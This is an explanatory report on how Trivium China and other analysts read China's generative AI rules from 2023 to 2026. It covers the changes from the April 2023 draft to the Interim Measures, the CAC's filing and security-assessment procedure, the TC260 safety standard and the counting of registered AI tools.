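# Trivium China on China's generative AI rules, 2023 to 2026

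## Trivium China and how it says Beijing regulates AI

China was among the first countries to write binding national rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC and six other agencies published the final text, the Interim Measures, on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Trivium China, a consultancy that reads Chinese policy documents for paying clients, published a briefing on the April draft within three days and has followed the CAC's AI rules since.

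### The firm and what it publishes

Trey McArver co-founded Trivium in 2017 to advise multinational companies and international investors, according to CBBC's *Trey McArver*, a conference biography. Its technology team also briefs governments, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer*, a profile of the team's leader. The team's main product is Trivium Tech, a daily note on Chinese technology policy. Trivium offers it to enterprises but not to individuals, according to Trivium China's *Trivium Subscriptions*. Individuals can buy a more general newsletter, and Trivium also publishes a free daily email and podcast.

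Trivium China says in *Our process* that its analysts go through hundreds of Chinese-language laws, policies, articles and reports every weekday, and it promises facts without an agenda. Elsewhere on its website, it says that it uses only public material. It therefore infers the CAC's aims from published texts and from what officials and their advisers say in public. Many of its customers must comply with these rules or have money in companies that must, so Trivium has good reason to look first at what a rule will cost a business.

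Kendra Schaefer has been the firm's main public voice on AI rules. In April 2023 she was a partner and led the technology practice. Trivium China's *Beijing unwinds the Meta-Manus deal* (2026), a May 2026 podcast notice, lists her as Head of Tech Policy Research. Tom Nunlist, a senior analyst in 2023, was Associate Director by March 2025, when CKGSB interviewed him on data regulation for *Cross-border data laws* (2025). In January 2026, Trivium China (2026) introduced Linghao Bao to its podcast listeners as lead analyst for AI and semiconductors.

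Most of what Trivium China writes about AI rules goes to subscribers, and the public can read only the opening lines. *Flash Talk* (2023), its 14 April briefing on the CAC's draft, is typical. It calls the draft's limits on training data a bombshell and says Schaefer and Nunlist will discuss the impact, but the public text breaks off mid-word. Now and then the firm republishes a subscriber note for free, as it did with *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?*. Otherwise, its public position on a rule is limited to its free reports, its podcast and its analysts' interviews, while its detailed advice goes only to clients.

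### What counts as a rule, and how one gets made

China governs AI through agency rules and technical standards rather than a single AI statute. A text's legal rank strongly affects how quickly officials can write and change it.

The Legislation Law sets the ranks (English text in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Statutes rank highest, below only the constitution. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes them, and the president signs them. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* explains that a text is an administrative regulation only if the premier has signed a State Council order promulgating it. Departmental rules rank below these and need only an order signed by the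 head of the agency. The CAC's AI rules are departmental rules, whether they are titled "measures" or "provisions".

A departmental rule must implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, it may not add to anyone's obligations or to the agency's own powers. When a subject falls under several agencies, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or issue a rule together, which is presumably why seven agencies jointly issued the Interim Measures. Rules from different agencies have equal authority, and if two of them conflict, the State Council decides.

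Technical standards do not appear in this ranking. They fill in the practical detail that a rule leaves out, and TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, does most of this work for AI. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of its AI safety group in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

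The legal scholar Jamie Horsley's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) describes four stages in making a departmental rule. An agency first puts the rule in its annual plan. It then writes a draft and publishes it for comment, generally for at least thirty days. Its legal office examines the draft, circulates it through the government and may open another round of comments. Finally, the agency decides on the rule and issues it. The procedures also require rules to carry out the Communist Party's line and policies, and they make the Party's prior approval part of the process. The April draft was open for comment for the minimum thirty days, counting the day of publication, since DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* gives 10 May as the closing date.

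The procedures do not require the agency to explain what it did with the comments. Horsley found this omission particularly disappointing, and it shapes how outsiders work. Schaefer compares the final version with the draft and infers from the changes what people must have complained about. This can be persuasive, but it remains guesswork about who said what to whom.

### Three algorithm rules in two years

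The CAC had been through this process twice before it regulated chatbots. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, calls the CAC the clear bureaucratic leader in Chinese AI governance and traces the rules to the concerns that prompted them.

| Rule | Draft | Final text | Issued by | Original worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | CAC and three other agencies | Algorithms deciding what news people see |
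| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | CAC and two other agencies | Deepfakes |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |

The rule on recommendation algorithms goes back to 2017, when the Party moved against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok, because software was choosing what users read and the Party was losing control of the agenda. The rule created the registry where developers must file details of their algorithms, and the CAC has used it in each rule since.

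"Deep synthesis" means machine-generated or machine-edited text, images, audio and video. According to Sheehan, Tencent popularised the term as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and it ended up in the rule's title. The final text came out five days before ChatGPT. About three months after the rule took effect, the CAC published its generative AI draft, which covered almost the same ground with more emphasis on text and training data.

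### Schaefer's account

Schaefer gave her general view of how Beijing regulates AI in the 11 May 2023 episode of Sinica, a podcast on Chinese current affairs. The China Project published the transcript as *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. Daum, the other guest, is a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center who had translated the April draft into English.

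In her view, Chinese regulators look more at what an algorithm does than at the product around it. As she paraphrased the 2021 rule, it covers any algorithm that takes in a constant stream of data from a large group of users and makes a recommendation from it. That includes the software that sets delivery schedules, as well as the shopping suggestions and social media feeds that most people associate with "recommendation engine". If one driver runs several red lights and makes a trip in fifteen minutes, the algorithm sets fifteen minutes as the expected time for the next driver. The deep synthesis rule is just as broad. Officials were worried about fake videos, but they wrote a rule for AI editing of any medium and included chatbots in it, before ChatGPT had drawn attention.

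In Sheehan's slightly different account of the delivery story, the rule began as a measure about news and content. Officials "tacked on" scheduling and pricing later, after journalists and academics had documented delivery workers' conditions and the public had become angry. If that is right, the rule is broad less because of a theory of algorithmic function than because officials added provisions in response to complaints while they were still drafting it.

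The April draft also fits the functional reading poorly. Schaefer said that ChatGPT clearly fell under the deep synthesis rule, and Daum saw hardly any difference in what the two texts covered. Schaefer's explanation for the new rule was that ChatGPT raised questions about training data that the earlier one had not dealt with. This seems fair, but it means that a product prompted the new rule and that function at most determined its scope.

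Her account of speed has held up better. She said on the podcast that Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", much as start-ups do. They will publish a text that is unfinished, very broad, or little more than a statement of intent they cannot yet enforce, then revise it or add a supporting rule when it doesn't work. She attributed this to one-party rule, which lets officials revise a text without having to win an argument each time. In Europe and the United States, she said, revision is so laborious that legislators spend years trying to get the first version right. She had made the same case in April in The New York Times' *Chatbots must toe the Party line* (2023), describing China's approach with Silicon Valley's old motto, "move fast and break things".

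The dates in the table support her claim for generative AI, whose rules went from draft to final text in three months. The deep synthesis rules took ten, and the concerns behind both earlier sets of rules date to 2017–2019, so quick drafting can follow years of concern. One-party rule cannot fully explain the speed, because the same party controls the legislature, which has moved slowly. Trivium China's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the justice minister was still promising to speed up research into AI legislation. The rules' lower legal rank probably explains much of the difference. The CAC can issue a rule on its director's signature, whereas a bill has to get through the Standing Committee, which can drop it if serious disagreement has held it up for two years.

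The CAC has since described itself in much the same way. In June 2026 its legal bureau published an explanation of its new rules on human-like AI services, and Trivium China's *CAC pursues "small, fast, flexible" approach to AI regulation* (2026) noted that officials repeatedly use the phrase quoted in its title. This is good evidence that the speed is deliberate, but it doesn't show whether the quick rules are later revised, as Schaefer's account requires.

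Daum agreed that the regulators were nimble, because they are willing to walk back some of their rules. New rules for emerging industries are often aspirational, setting out principles that leave companies room to grow, but he cautioned that rules on speech are different. China regulated speech long before it had an internet, and breaking those rules has real consequences. A company that assumed the April draft was only a first attempt that nobody would enforce would have been wrong about the parts on content.

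### Sweet and sour

Schaefer also objected that foreign readers see the real censorship in these texts and assume the rest is for show. She said almost every Chinese internet policy has a bit of sweet and a bit of sour. The sour part is political, requiring new technology to uphold "socialist core values" and giving the state more control over what circulates online. The sweet part is consumer protection, which she considered genuine and in many cases stronger than anything in Western democracies.

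For example, Sheehan lists provisions in the rule on recommendation algorithms that require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to intervene manually in lists of trending topics so that these reflect government priorities. Under the same rule, users can switch off algorithmic recommendations, delete the tags that platforms use to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. The rule also bars excessive price discrimination.

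Schaefer said the Chinese government can censor heavily and still care about privacy because it means something different by the word. In her account, European privacy law protects a person's data from companies, criminals and the state, while in China the state and the citizen together protect the data from companies and criminals. She called this a wild oversimplification, but it explains how strict privacy rules can coexist with real-name registration, which links online accounts to national IDs through phone numbers. Daum pointed out that other users may see only an alias, while the authorities keep a record they can consult when something goes wrong.

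Schaefer argued that Beijing therefore has every incentive to enforce consumer privacy against companies, since the state loses nothing by doing so. This is convincing as an argument about motive but weaker as evidence of what happens in practice. She specified that Chinese users are better protected than Americans "on paper", and she cited no enforcement cases.

### Daum's patches

Daum saw Beijing's approach as a series of repairs rather than the method Schaefer described. He thought Bill Clinton was right to say that controlling the internet would be like trying to nail Jell-O to a wall, though people now quote the remark to show how wrong Clinton was about Chinese censorship. In Daum's view, China has been hammering in new nails ever since. Livestreaming got its own rules when it became popular, and so did comment sections, instant messaging and e-commerce. The underlying concerns hardly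 change: content that could cause unrest, misinformation and, more recently, personal data. To Daum, the April draft was another "band aid" that hurriedly extended existing law to a new technology.

China does have long-term AI plans for shared computing power and a market in data. He complained that foreign governments and journalists give a quick fix from the CAC the same weight as these plans.

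This is compatible with most of what Schaefer said, since a regulator that patches quickly will also revise often. It conflicts more with Sheehan's view that the separate rules built on one another. He thought the agencies learned from each rule how to regulate AI and gained tools they could use in the next, above all the registry, and he expected the series to end in a national AI law. Later rules have kept using the registry, but China has not passed a national AI law, and in March 2026 Trivium China was still calling the result a patchwork.

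## What changed between the April 2023 draft and the July final text

Trivium China warned in the headline of its 14 April briefing that the CAC's draft "could blow up AIGC" (AI-generated content). Trivium singled out the draft's "broad, vague restrictions" on the data that companies may use to train models. Three months later, the final text reduced the strictest of those restrictions to a duty to make an effort and exempted research and in-house systems entirely, but it barely changed the rules on what a chatbot may say.

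### Why the training data clause caused alarm

Chatbots like ChatGPT rely on models trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. Article 7 of the draft, translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, set conditions for this training data. The data could not contain anything that infringed intellectual property. If it included personal information, the provider needed the person's consent or another legal ground. The provider also had to "be able to ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

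Schaefer called this guarantee "the kicker" when she discussed the draft on the Sinica podcast. In her admittedly simplified account, OpenAI had fed its model the internet, which is full of inaccurate, inauthentic and biased material. A developer who had to guarantee the opposite could not use the internet as training data, so no Chinese company could lawfully train a model the way OpenAI had. When Tsinghua University and others announced models trained like ChatGPT, she wanted to know what data they had used. She also asked who would decide what counted as authentic or objective, and Daum confirmed that the law has no definitions.

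Schaefer's argument assumes that the guarantee covers every document. The word "diversity" fits this reading badly, because only a collection of documents can be diverse. A lenient official could therefore have judged the dataset as a whole, but nothing in the draft required officials to read it that way, and a company that guessed wrong would have been liable. In DigiChina's forum, Helen Toner, one of the draft's translators and a member of OpenAI's board at the time, reached much the same conclusion as Schaefer. She thought Chinese developers would most likely struggle to assemble datasets big enough to keep up with foreign rivals, though the rule might also push them to build better filters.

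Daum agreed that the guarantee was unworkable. A painting of a unicorn is false, since unicorns don't exist, but a scan of it can be an accurate copy. He thought the other conditions were a problem too. The draft's ban on data that infringed copyright was circular until someone settled whether training on a copyrighted work infringes copyright at all. He suspected the answer would depend on the output, for example on whether the product competed with the original author's work.

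On personal information, he asked what would happen to a street photo with a stranger in the background, which China's privacy law allows. The draft accepted legal grounds other than consent, so a developer would not always have had to track down the stranger, but it didn't explain how to decide when those grounds applied to training.

### What Schaefer expected to happen

Schaefer stressed that the April text was only a draft. She expected companies to tell the CAC, "You guys are going to kill us on this", and expected the final text to show where they had complained.

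She also thought the likely result in the short to medium term was generative AI for narrow business uses. A carmaker knows where its own customer data came from and can anonymise it, and regulators can check a single, well-defined application. Kaiser Kuo, the podcast's host, objected that nobody needs a gigantic model for such small tasks. Schaefer agreed, and added that the outcome would depend on the final version. Daum was less convinced. He expected AI-generated content to keep spreading on Chinese social media because people want it, and the authorities to step in when it caused a disturbance.

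In the DigiChina forum, Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, also predicted task-specific services, but largely because of industrial policy and Baidu's partnerships with makers of cars and household goods. So if Chinese companies did concentrate on business uses, the training data clause would not necessarily be the cause.

### The two texts compared

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the English translation of the final text from Daum's website, China Law Translate. These are the main differences from the draft:

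| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development, use and public services, in ambiguous wording (Art. 2) | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt (Art. 2) |
| Training data quality | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Take effective measures to increase them (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
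| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Real-name checks | Required (Art. 9) | No clause |
| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned (Art. 11) | No clause |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
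| Fine where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |
| Services from abroad | No clause | The CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" (Art. 20) |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

**Scope.** Under the final text, a company or university can build a model and use it internally without taking on any of the duties in the Interim Measures. Article 2 of the draft was ambiguous on this point. It seemed to cover research, which puzzled Toner because the later articles dealt only with providers. But the Chinese sentence joins its two halves with just a comma, so it can also mean that the rules apply only to those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public.

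The exemption's boundary is still unclear. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports letting exempt organisations supply the technology to one another. But lawyers at Covington & Burling warned on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that a broad reading of "public" could make the exemption less clear. The final text also leaves news, publishing, film and artistic creation to any separate rules the state may have. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) suggests that these fields could face tighter control, such as licensing.

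**Training data.** Sun and Zeng describe the new wording as a move from a duty about outcomes to a duty about conduct. A developer could break the draft rule simply because some of its data was false, whereas it breaks the final rule if it has not done enough to improve the data. This is a big concession but a vague one, since Inside Privacy found it unclear what documents would satisfy a regulator.

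The concession covers only data quality. The agencies did remove the sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, as Library of Congress' *China*, a legal note, reports. But the new Article 7 begins by requiring data from lawful sources, and it extends this requirement to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their own products. The condition on personal information is essentially unchanged. The copyright condition now bars infringing other people's rights instead of using data with infringing content, but it is just as circular as the version Daum criticised.

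**Security assessments.** The draft required an assessment and a filing for every generative AI service open to the public. The final text limits both to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". It also drops the explicit requirement to complete them before launch, as Jia and Wang (2023) noticed in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*. The narrower wording probably helps a tool that makes product photos more than it helps a general chatbot, which people can ask about politics.

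**Privacy.** Jia and Wang inferred from the missing real-name clause that people could now technically use these services anonymously. That is doubtful, because the draft's clause merely applied the Cybersecurity Law, which is still in force. The removal of the profiling ban matters more, and Sun and Zeng conclude that providers have more freedom to build profiles from what users type. The agencies also narrowed the duty to prevent addiction and over-reliance from all users to minors. However, they added a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information and a duty to handle people's requests to see and copy their data. Most of what the agencies weakened in this revision was consumer protection, the sweet part in Schaefer's terms.

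**Prohibited output and penalties.** Sun and Zeng treat the removal of the three-month retraining deadline as a relaxation, which it is for providers. But the final text still lists retraining as a way to correct a model, and providers now have to report illegal content to the authorities. Under the draft, a provider had to suspend or cut off anyone who broke the law or violated business ethics, for example by producing spam. The final text covers only illegal activity and lets the provider start with a warning, but the provider must keep a record and report the user.

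The draft's fine applied only where existing laws had no penalty, and its maximum was about US$13,920, according to the Library of Congress. A company that can afford to train a large model would worry far more about an order to suspend its service, which regulators can still issue.

The final text expanded the draft's single article on state support for innovation to three. These give development and security equal weight, provide for "tolerant and cautious" regulation by category, and call for shared computing resources and public platforms for training data. The articles only encourage such measures, so a company can't use them to demand a dataset. Still, public data would ease the shortage that Toner feared the draft would cause.

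The list of issuing agencies changed in the same direction. Six agencies joined the CAC in issuing the final text: the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the ministries for education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Sun and Zeng conclude that the CAC has a less prominent role and that other agencies will be in charge of promoting AI. Fortune (2023) took the breadth of the list as a sign that the government wants virtually every industry to use the technology.

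### What stayed

Both versions require generative AI to follow "socialist core values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The final text also bans content that harms the nation's image. It replaces "false information" with "fake and harmful information", which probably gives chatbots more room for harmless mistakes. Dropping the demand for true output also made sense because, as Sheehan had pointed out in the DigiChina forum, truth is not a sensible test for an AI-generated image.

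The final text adds only health to the grounds on which discrimination is banned. Article 4 of the draft already listed eight, including age, region and profession. Jia and Wang saw a new burden because they counted only race, nationality and gender in the draft.

Under the final text, providers are still responsible for what their systems produce. The draft made them liable as producers of the generated content, a term Chinese law had not defined. The final version calls them "producers of online information content", a category the CAC created in 2019 for people and organisations that create, copy or publish material online. Sun and Zeng find this category an awkward fit because the user prompts the chatbot.

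The final text kept this liability for companies that offer their models through an API, an interface that lets other companies build products on a model, because its definition of a provider includes them. Toner had wondered whether it would, since she thought it was too simple to hold the developer responsible for every choice its customers make. In Inside Privacy's reading, the developer of a model and the company that offers it to the public could both be liable. The final text also kept the duty to label AI-generated images and video.

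### A chatbot trained on scraped text

Suppose a Chinese company copies ten million web pages, trains a chatbot on them and opens it to the public. The pages include a newspaper article, a forum post about a named person's illness and an advertisement for a fake cancer cure.

Under the draft, the advertisement alone puts the company in breach, because the company cannot ensure that its data is true. Deleting that page doesn't help much, since the other pages will also contain falsehoods. The article raises the unanswered copyright question, and the company needs consent or another legal ground to use the forum post. Before launch, the company must complete a security assessment and a filing. It must also check its users' identities. If the chatbot recommends the fake cure, the company has also broken the rule that output must be true, and it has three months to retrain the model to prevent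 this from happening again.

Under the Interim Measures, the advertisement is no longer a breach in itself. The company must show that it took effective measures, which might mean excluding unreliable sites and checking samples of the data. The newspaper article and the forum post pose the same problems as before. The company probably still needs the assessment, because a general chatbot could plausibly influence public opinion. If the chatbot recommends the cure, the company must stop and remove any illegal content, correct the model and report the matter, but it has no fixed deadline.

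If the company gives the chatbot only to its own staff, the Interim Measures don't apply, although copyright and privacy law still do. The final text therefore removed the obstacle that worried Schaefer most but left Daum's questions about copyright and consent largely unanswered.

### How the forecasts turned out

The CAC softened the training data clause where Schaefer had expected companies to push for changes. Sun and Zeng link several of the changes to input from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other technology companies, and from research institutes close to the ministries. They are cautious about this link because the CAC did not have to explain its changes. They also report that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only thirteen days after the comment period closed, so either the complaints persuaded the CAC very quickly or it was already prepared to give way.

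*China's censors back down on generative AI* (2023), from the German China think tank MERICS, makes the stronger claim that the CAC "had to back down". Pressure from higher in the government may also have mattered. Jia and Wang note that the final text appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies and gave them an encouraging message.

Trivium China has not made its verdict on the final text public. It covered rules on AI-generated content in a video for subscribers on 26 July, but the public notice only lists the topic. Its other notes from these months are more useful on how companies behaved. In May, while the rules for generative AI were still a draft, *Getting out in front of it* (2023) observed that Douyin's new policy on AI-generated content closely followed China's new AI regulations. On 1 August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed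 more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese app stores. According to *App(le) picking* (2023), Apple told developers that the apps contained illegal content and tied the removal to China's recent AI rules. Apple evidently still took the content rules seriously, even though the final text was softer than the draft.

Schaefer's forecast about narrow business uses held for a few months. On 12 July, Lincoln Daily News' *China's slow AI roll-out points to its tech sector's new regulatory* (2023) reported that most Chinese technology companies were concentrating on industrial applications for the moment. Analysts quoted there said this suited Beijing's priorities, which supports Creemers's explanation as much as hers. On 31 August, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect, Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the Chinese public, and Trivium China's *Release the chatbots!* (2023) named SenseTime,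 Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax as releasing products too. Schaefer's forecast was conditional on the final text, so the launches don't count heavily against her, but Daum's expectation that public demand would prevail was closer to what happened.

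## Security assessments, filings and Trivium's registry data

A single sentence in Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the earlier rule on recommendation algorithms. In practice, the CAC tests chatbots before the public can use them. A company reading Article 17 in August 2023 could have expected only light paperwork, because the earlier rule lets providers file up to ten working days after launch.

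*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise spoke to several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points and said the process kept changing, so the steps below are typical rather than fixed.

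### From application to listing

A company that trained a chatbot on ten million scraped web pages, like the one in the previous section, usually starts with the older of the CAC's two filing systems, which is used for the deep synthesis list. It submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report. Companies that supply the technology to others must also file. Baidu filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and website and again for the products it sells to businesses. For many tools the process ends at this stage, which the lawyers considered largely a formality.

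A public chatbot also has to get onto the generative AI list, which is much harder. The company submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers said that outside agencies do this testing for the CAC. If the testers dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to the central CAC. They agreed that the tests focus on what the chatbot will say.

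Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announce successful filings, and the central CAC compiles them into a national list. Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months in *China's AI Landscape*, a later ChinaTalk analysis of the registry. Once a chatbot is online, the company must display the model's name and filing number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services.

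The local cyberspace office registers apps that only call someone else's filed model, and the CAC counts them separately from filings. Chinese distinguishes this registration (*dengji*) from a filing (*bei'an*), but Trivium uses "registration" for both in English.

### What the standard tests

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the standard that supports these reviews. The final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It quantifies some of the requirements that the Interim Measures had described only as "effective measures".

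Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open-source dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company cannot use the source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters everything it keeps. A health forum where one post in a hundred advertises a fake cancer cure would pass both checks, and the company would then have to try to filter out the advertisements.

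The standard lists 31 types of risk, of which 29 apply to training data. A May 2024 draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), had the same number. The draft's list starts with violations of socialist core values, from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, followed by discrimination.

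To test the model, the company can keep a bank of questions likely to provoke risky answers. At least 90% of the sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so the company can't meet it by filtering the output for keywords. The company also can't train the model to refuse every awkward question, because the model must answer any question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal or unhealthy content.

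The four qualities that alarmed Schaefer in the April draft reappear here in a milder form. Annotation rules must help annotators produce data that is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse. A company can do that far more easily for examples its own staff have annotated than for the whole internet. The standard does less to resolve Daum's questions about copyright and personal information. Its copyright rule, that companies must not infringe other people's lawful rights, is as circular as before. On personal information, it requires consent and compliance with "other circumstances" in law, and the English translation does not make clear whether another legal ground can replace consent.

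Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both versions, doubts that companies rushing out new models will follow all these requirements. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) calls the extent of compliance unclear. Compliance seems most doubtful for the data checks, which companies carry out themselves. The chatbot's answers are harder to fake when officials have an account.

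### Registration or licensing?

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who interpret the procedure in opposite ways. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang says lawyers have observed that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Sheehan thinks regulators began to treat registration "more like a licensing regime" by accepting it only once they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

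Trivium's wording has shifted between approval and registration. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, a June 2024 backgrounder by Schaefer and the technology analyst Paul Triolo, reported that the CAC had approved more than 40 large language models in six months and had granted "operational licenses" to 1,432 public-facing applications. In an April 2025 study, Schaefer wrote that companies must "register" their tools, but she also described the CAC as "approving" several hundred a month. She warned readers that she had glossed over the legal details.

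Whether registration is a license or a formality depends on the list. Most of those 1,432 applications must have come from the deep synthesis list, because only 190 models had completed the generative AI filing by August 2024. Triolo and Schaefer were therefore applying the word "licenses" mainly to a procedure that Bit Wise's lawyers considered a formality. For a public chatbot, Sheehan's reading is more convincing, since officials can keep the chatbot offline until they are satisfied. The agencies had cut the April draft's wording that required an assessment before launch, but the CAC restored the requirement in practice.

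It is hard to tell how strict this licensing is, because the CAC publishes only successes and a company never formally fails. It can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed the filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

Triolo and Schaefer also judged that the "regulatory churn" around language models had "settled down for the moment". That was a fair description of the published rules but less true of the procedure, which lawyers told Bit Wise in those same months was constantly changing. One said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering full reviews for high-risk models only. In August 2024, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs.

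### The missing clause on foreign models

The most consequential change that Triolo and Schaefer noticed was that the national standard omitted a clause from its forerunner, a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under that clause, companies could not offer the public a service built on another company's foundation model unless that model was registered, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains. Foreign developers were unlikely to register with the CAC, so Triolo and Schaefer thought the clause could have worked as a de facto ban on their models.

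The May 2024 draft standard dropped that requirement. Triolo and Schaefer concluded that regulators were, for now, more worried about harming innovation than about the security of foreign models, though they expected the leeway to be short-lived. Their conclusion is plausible, since some of the most dynamic Chinese AI companies were building on Llama, Meta's open model. But they inferred it from a deletion, as Schaefer did in his reading of the Interim Measures.

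They were right about the omission. The body of the draft only recommends that services disclose which foundation model they use. The final standard's provisions on training data, model training and model output don't restore the clause either, so they don't support the prediction that the leeway would soon end.

The CAC's procedure may still have some of the same effect. Local registration is for apps that call a filed model, so an app that sends its users' questions to an unfiled model abroad seems to be ineligible. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded open model is better placed, because Qian finds that the generative AI list includes such adaptations.

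Foreign brands can complete the filing as well. Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI were among seven on-phone services that did so in July 2026, according to Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026). These filings don't show whether foreign models can be approved, since a foreign brand can run a Chinese model on the phones it sells in China.

### Schaefer's count

The CAC publishes its lists, so anyone can count China's public AI tools. Schaefer counted them in April 2025 for Trivium China's free report *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. She collected the CAC's records in one spreadsheet and offered it for download. She called each entry a "generative algorithmic tool", whether it was a large language model or an app that makes product photos.

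| Finding, April 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Deep synthesis entries | 3,234 |
| Generative AI entries | 505 |
| All tools | 3,739 |
| New tools per month | About 250 to 300 |
| Business tools | 1,104, from about 650 companies |
| Tools with state-affiliated owners | About 834 (22%) |
| Tools from foreign multinationals | 19 (0.5%), from 13 companies |

Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, so Schaefer warned against using the number of entries to measure innovation. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu accounted for nearly 80% of the total. Among the foreign companies, only Canva, the Australian design firm, had registered a business tool. The others used AI to support what they already sold. IKEA, for example, had a shopping assistant in its app. Schaefer attributed the low foreign share to technical and regulatory barriers in China and to geopolitical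 risk.

The report is unusually open about its weak points, but some of them matter more than she suggests.

She expected "a few duplicates". If companies usually complete the deep synthesis filing before the generative AI one, as Bit Wise found, many of the 505 generative AI entries may also be on the deep synthesis list. If all of them were, the overlap would be 13.5% of her total. Products like Ernie, which have separate filings for consumers and businesses, would inflate the total further.

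Schaefer estimated that the advanced work happens among the 1,104 business tools. She reasoned that companies doing serious development are likely to sell other developers access through an API, while a company with only a consumer app is probably using someone else's model. This is a sensible first filter, but a company can also sell API access to a lightly modified open model. Schaefer suspected that most of the 971 tools with "large model" in their records were light adaptations of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Llama. Her figure of 650 companies is also approximate, because she counted 730 names and rounded down to allow for subsidiaries.

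For the breakdown by industry, Schaefer had DeepSeek's model assign each tool to a single sector and then checked 500 of the results. She said the model did fairly well but gave no error rate. The broad pattern would hold even with a fair number of mistakes, but they might reverse the order of education (222 tools) and health (203).

She identified state-affiliated owners through batch queries of government databases and expected some false matches. Her broad definition includes private companies in which a state investment fund holds a small stake. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, a newsletter article based on her data, presented the 22% as the share held by state-owned enterprises, a much stronger claim. The report gives the three state telecoms companies a total of 75 tools, but their individual counts of 41, 38 and 6 add up to 85.

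Qian, whose dataset builds partly on Trivium's, identifies two more problems with any count of this kind. New versions of a model rarely get a new entry, so such counts mostly miss the competition between leading developers to improve their models. Dozens of cities also pay companies for completing a filing, typically 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about US$70,000 to US$715,000), so some entries may exist mainly because of the subsidy.

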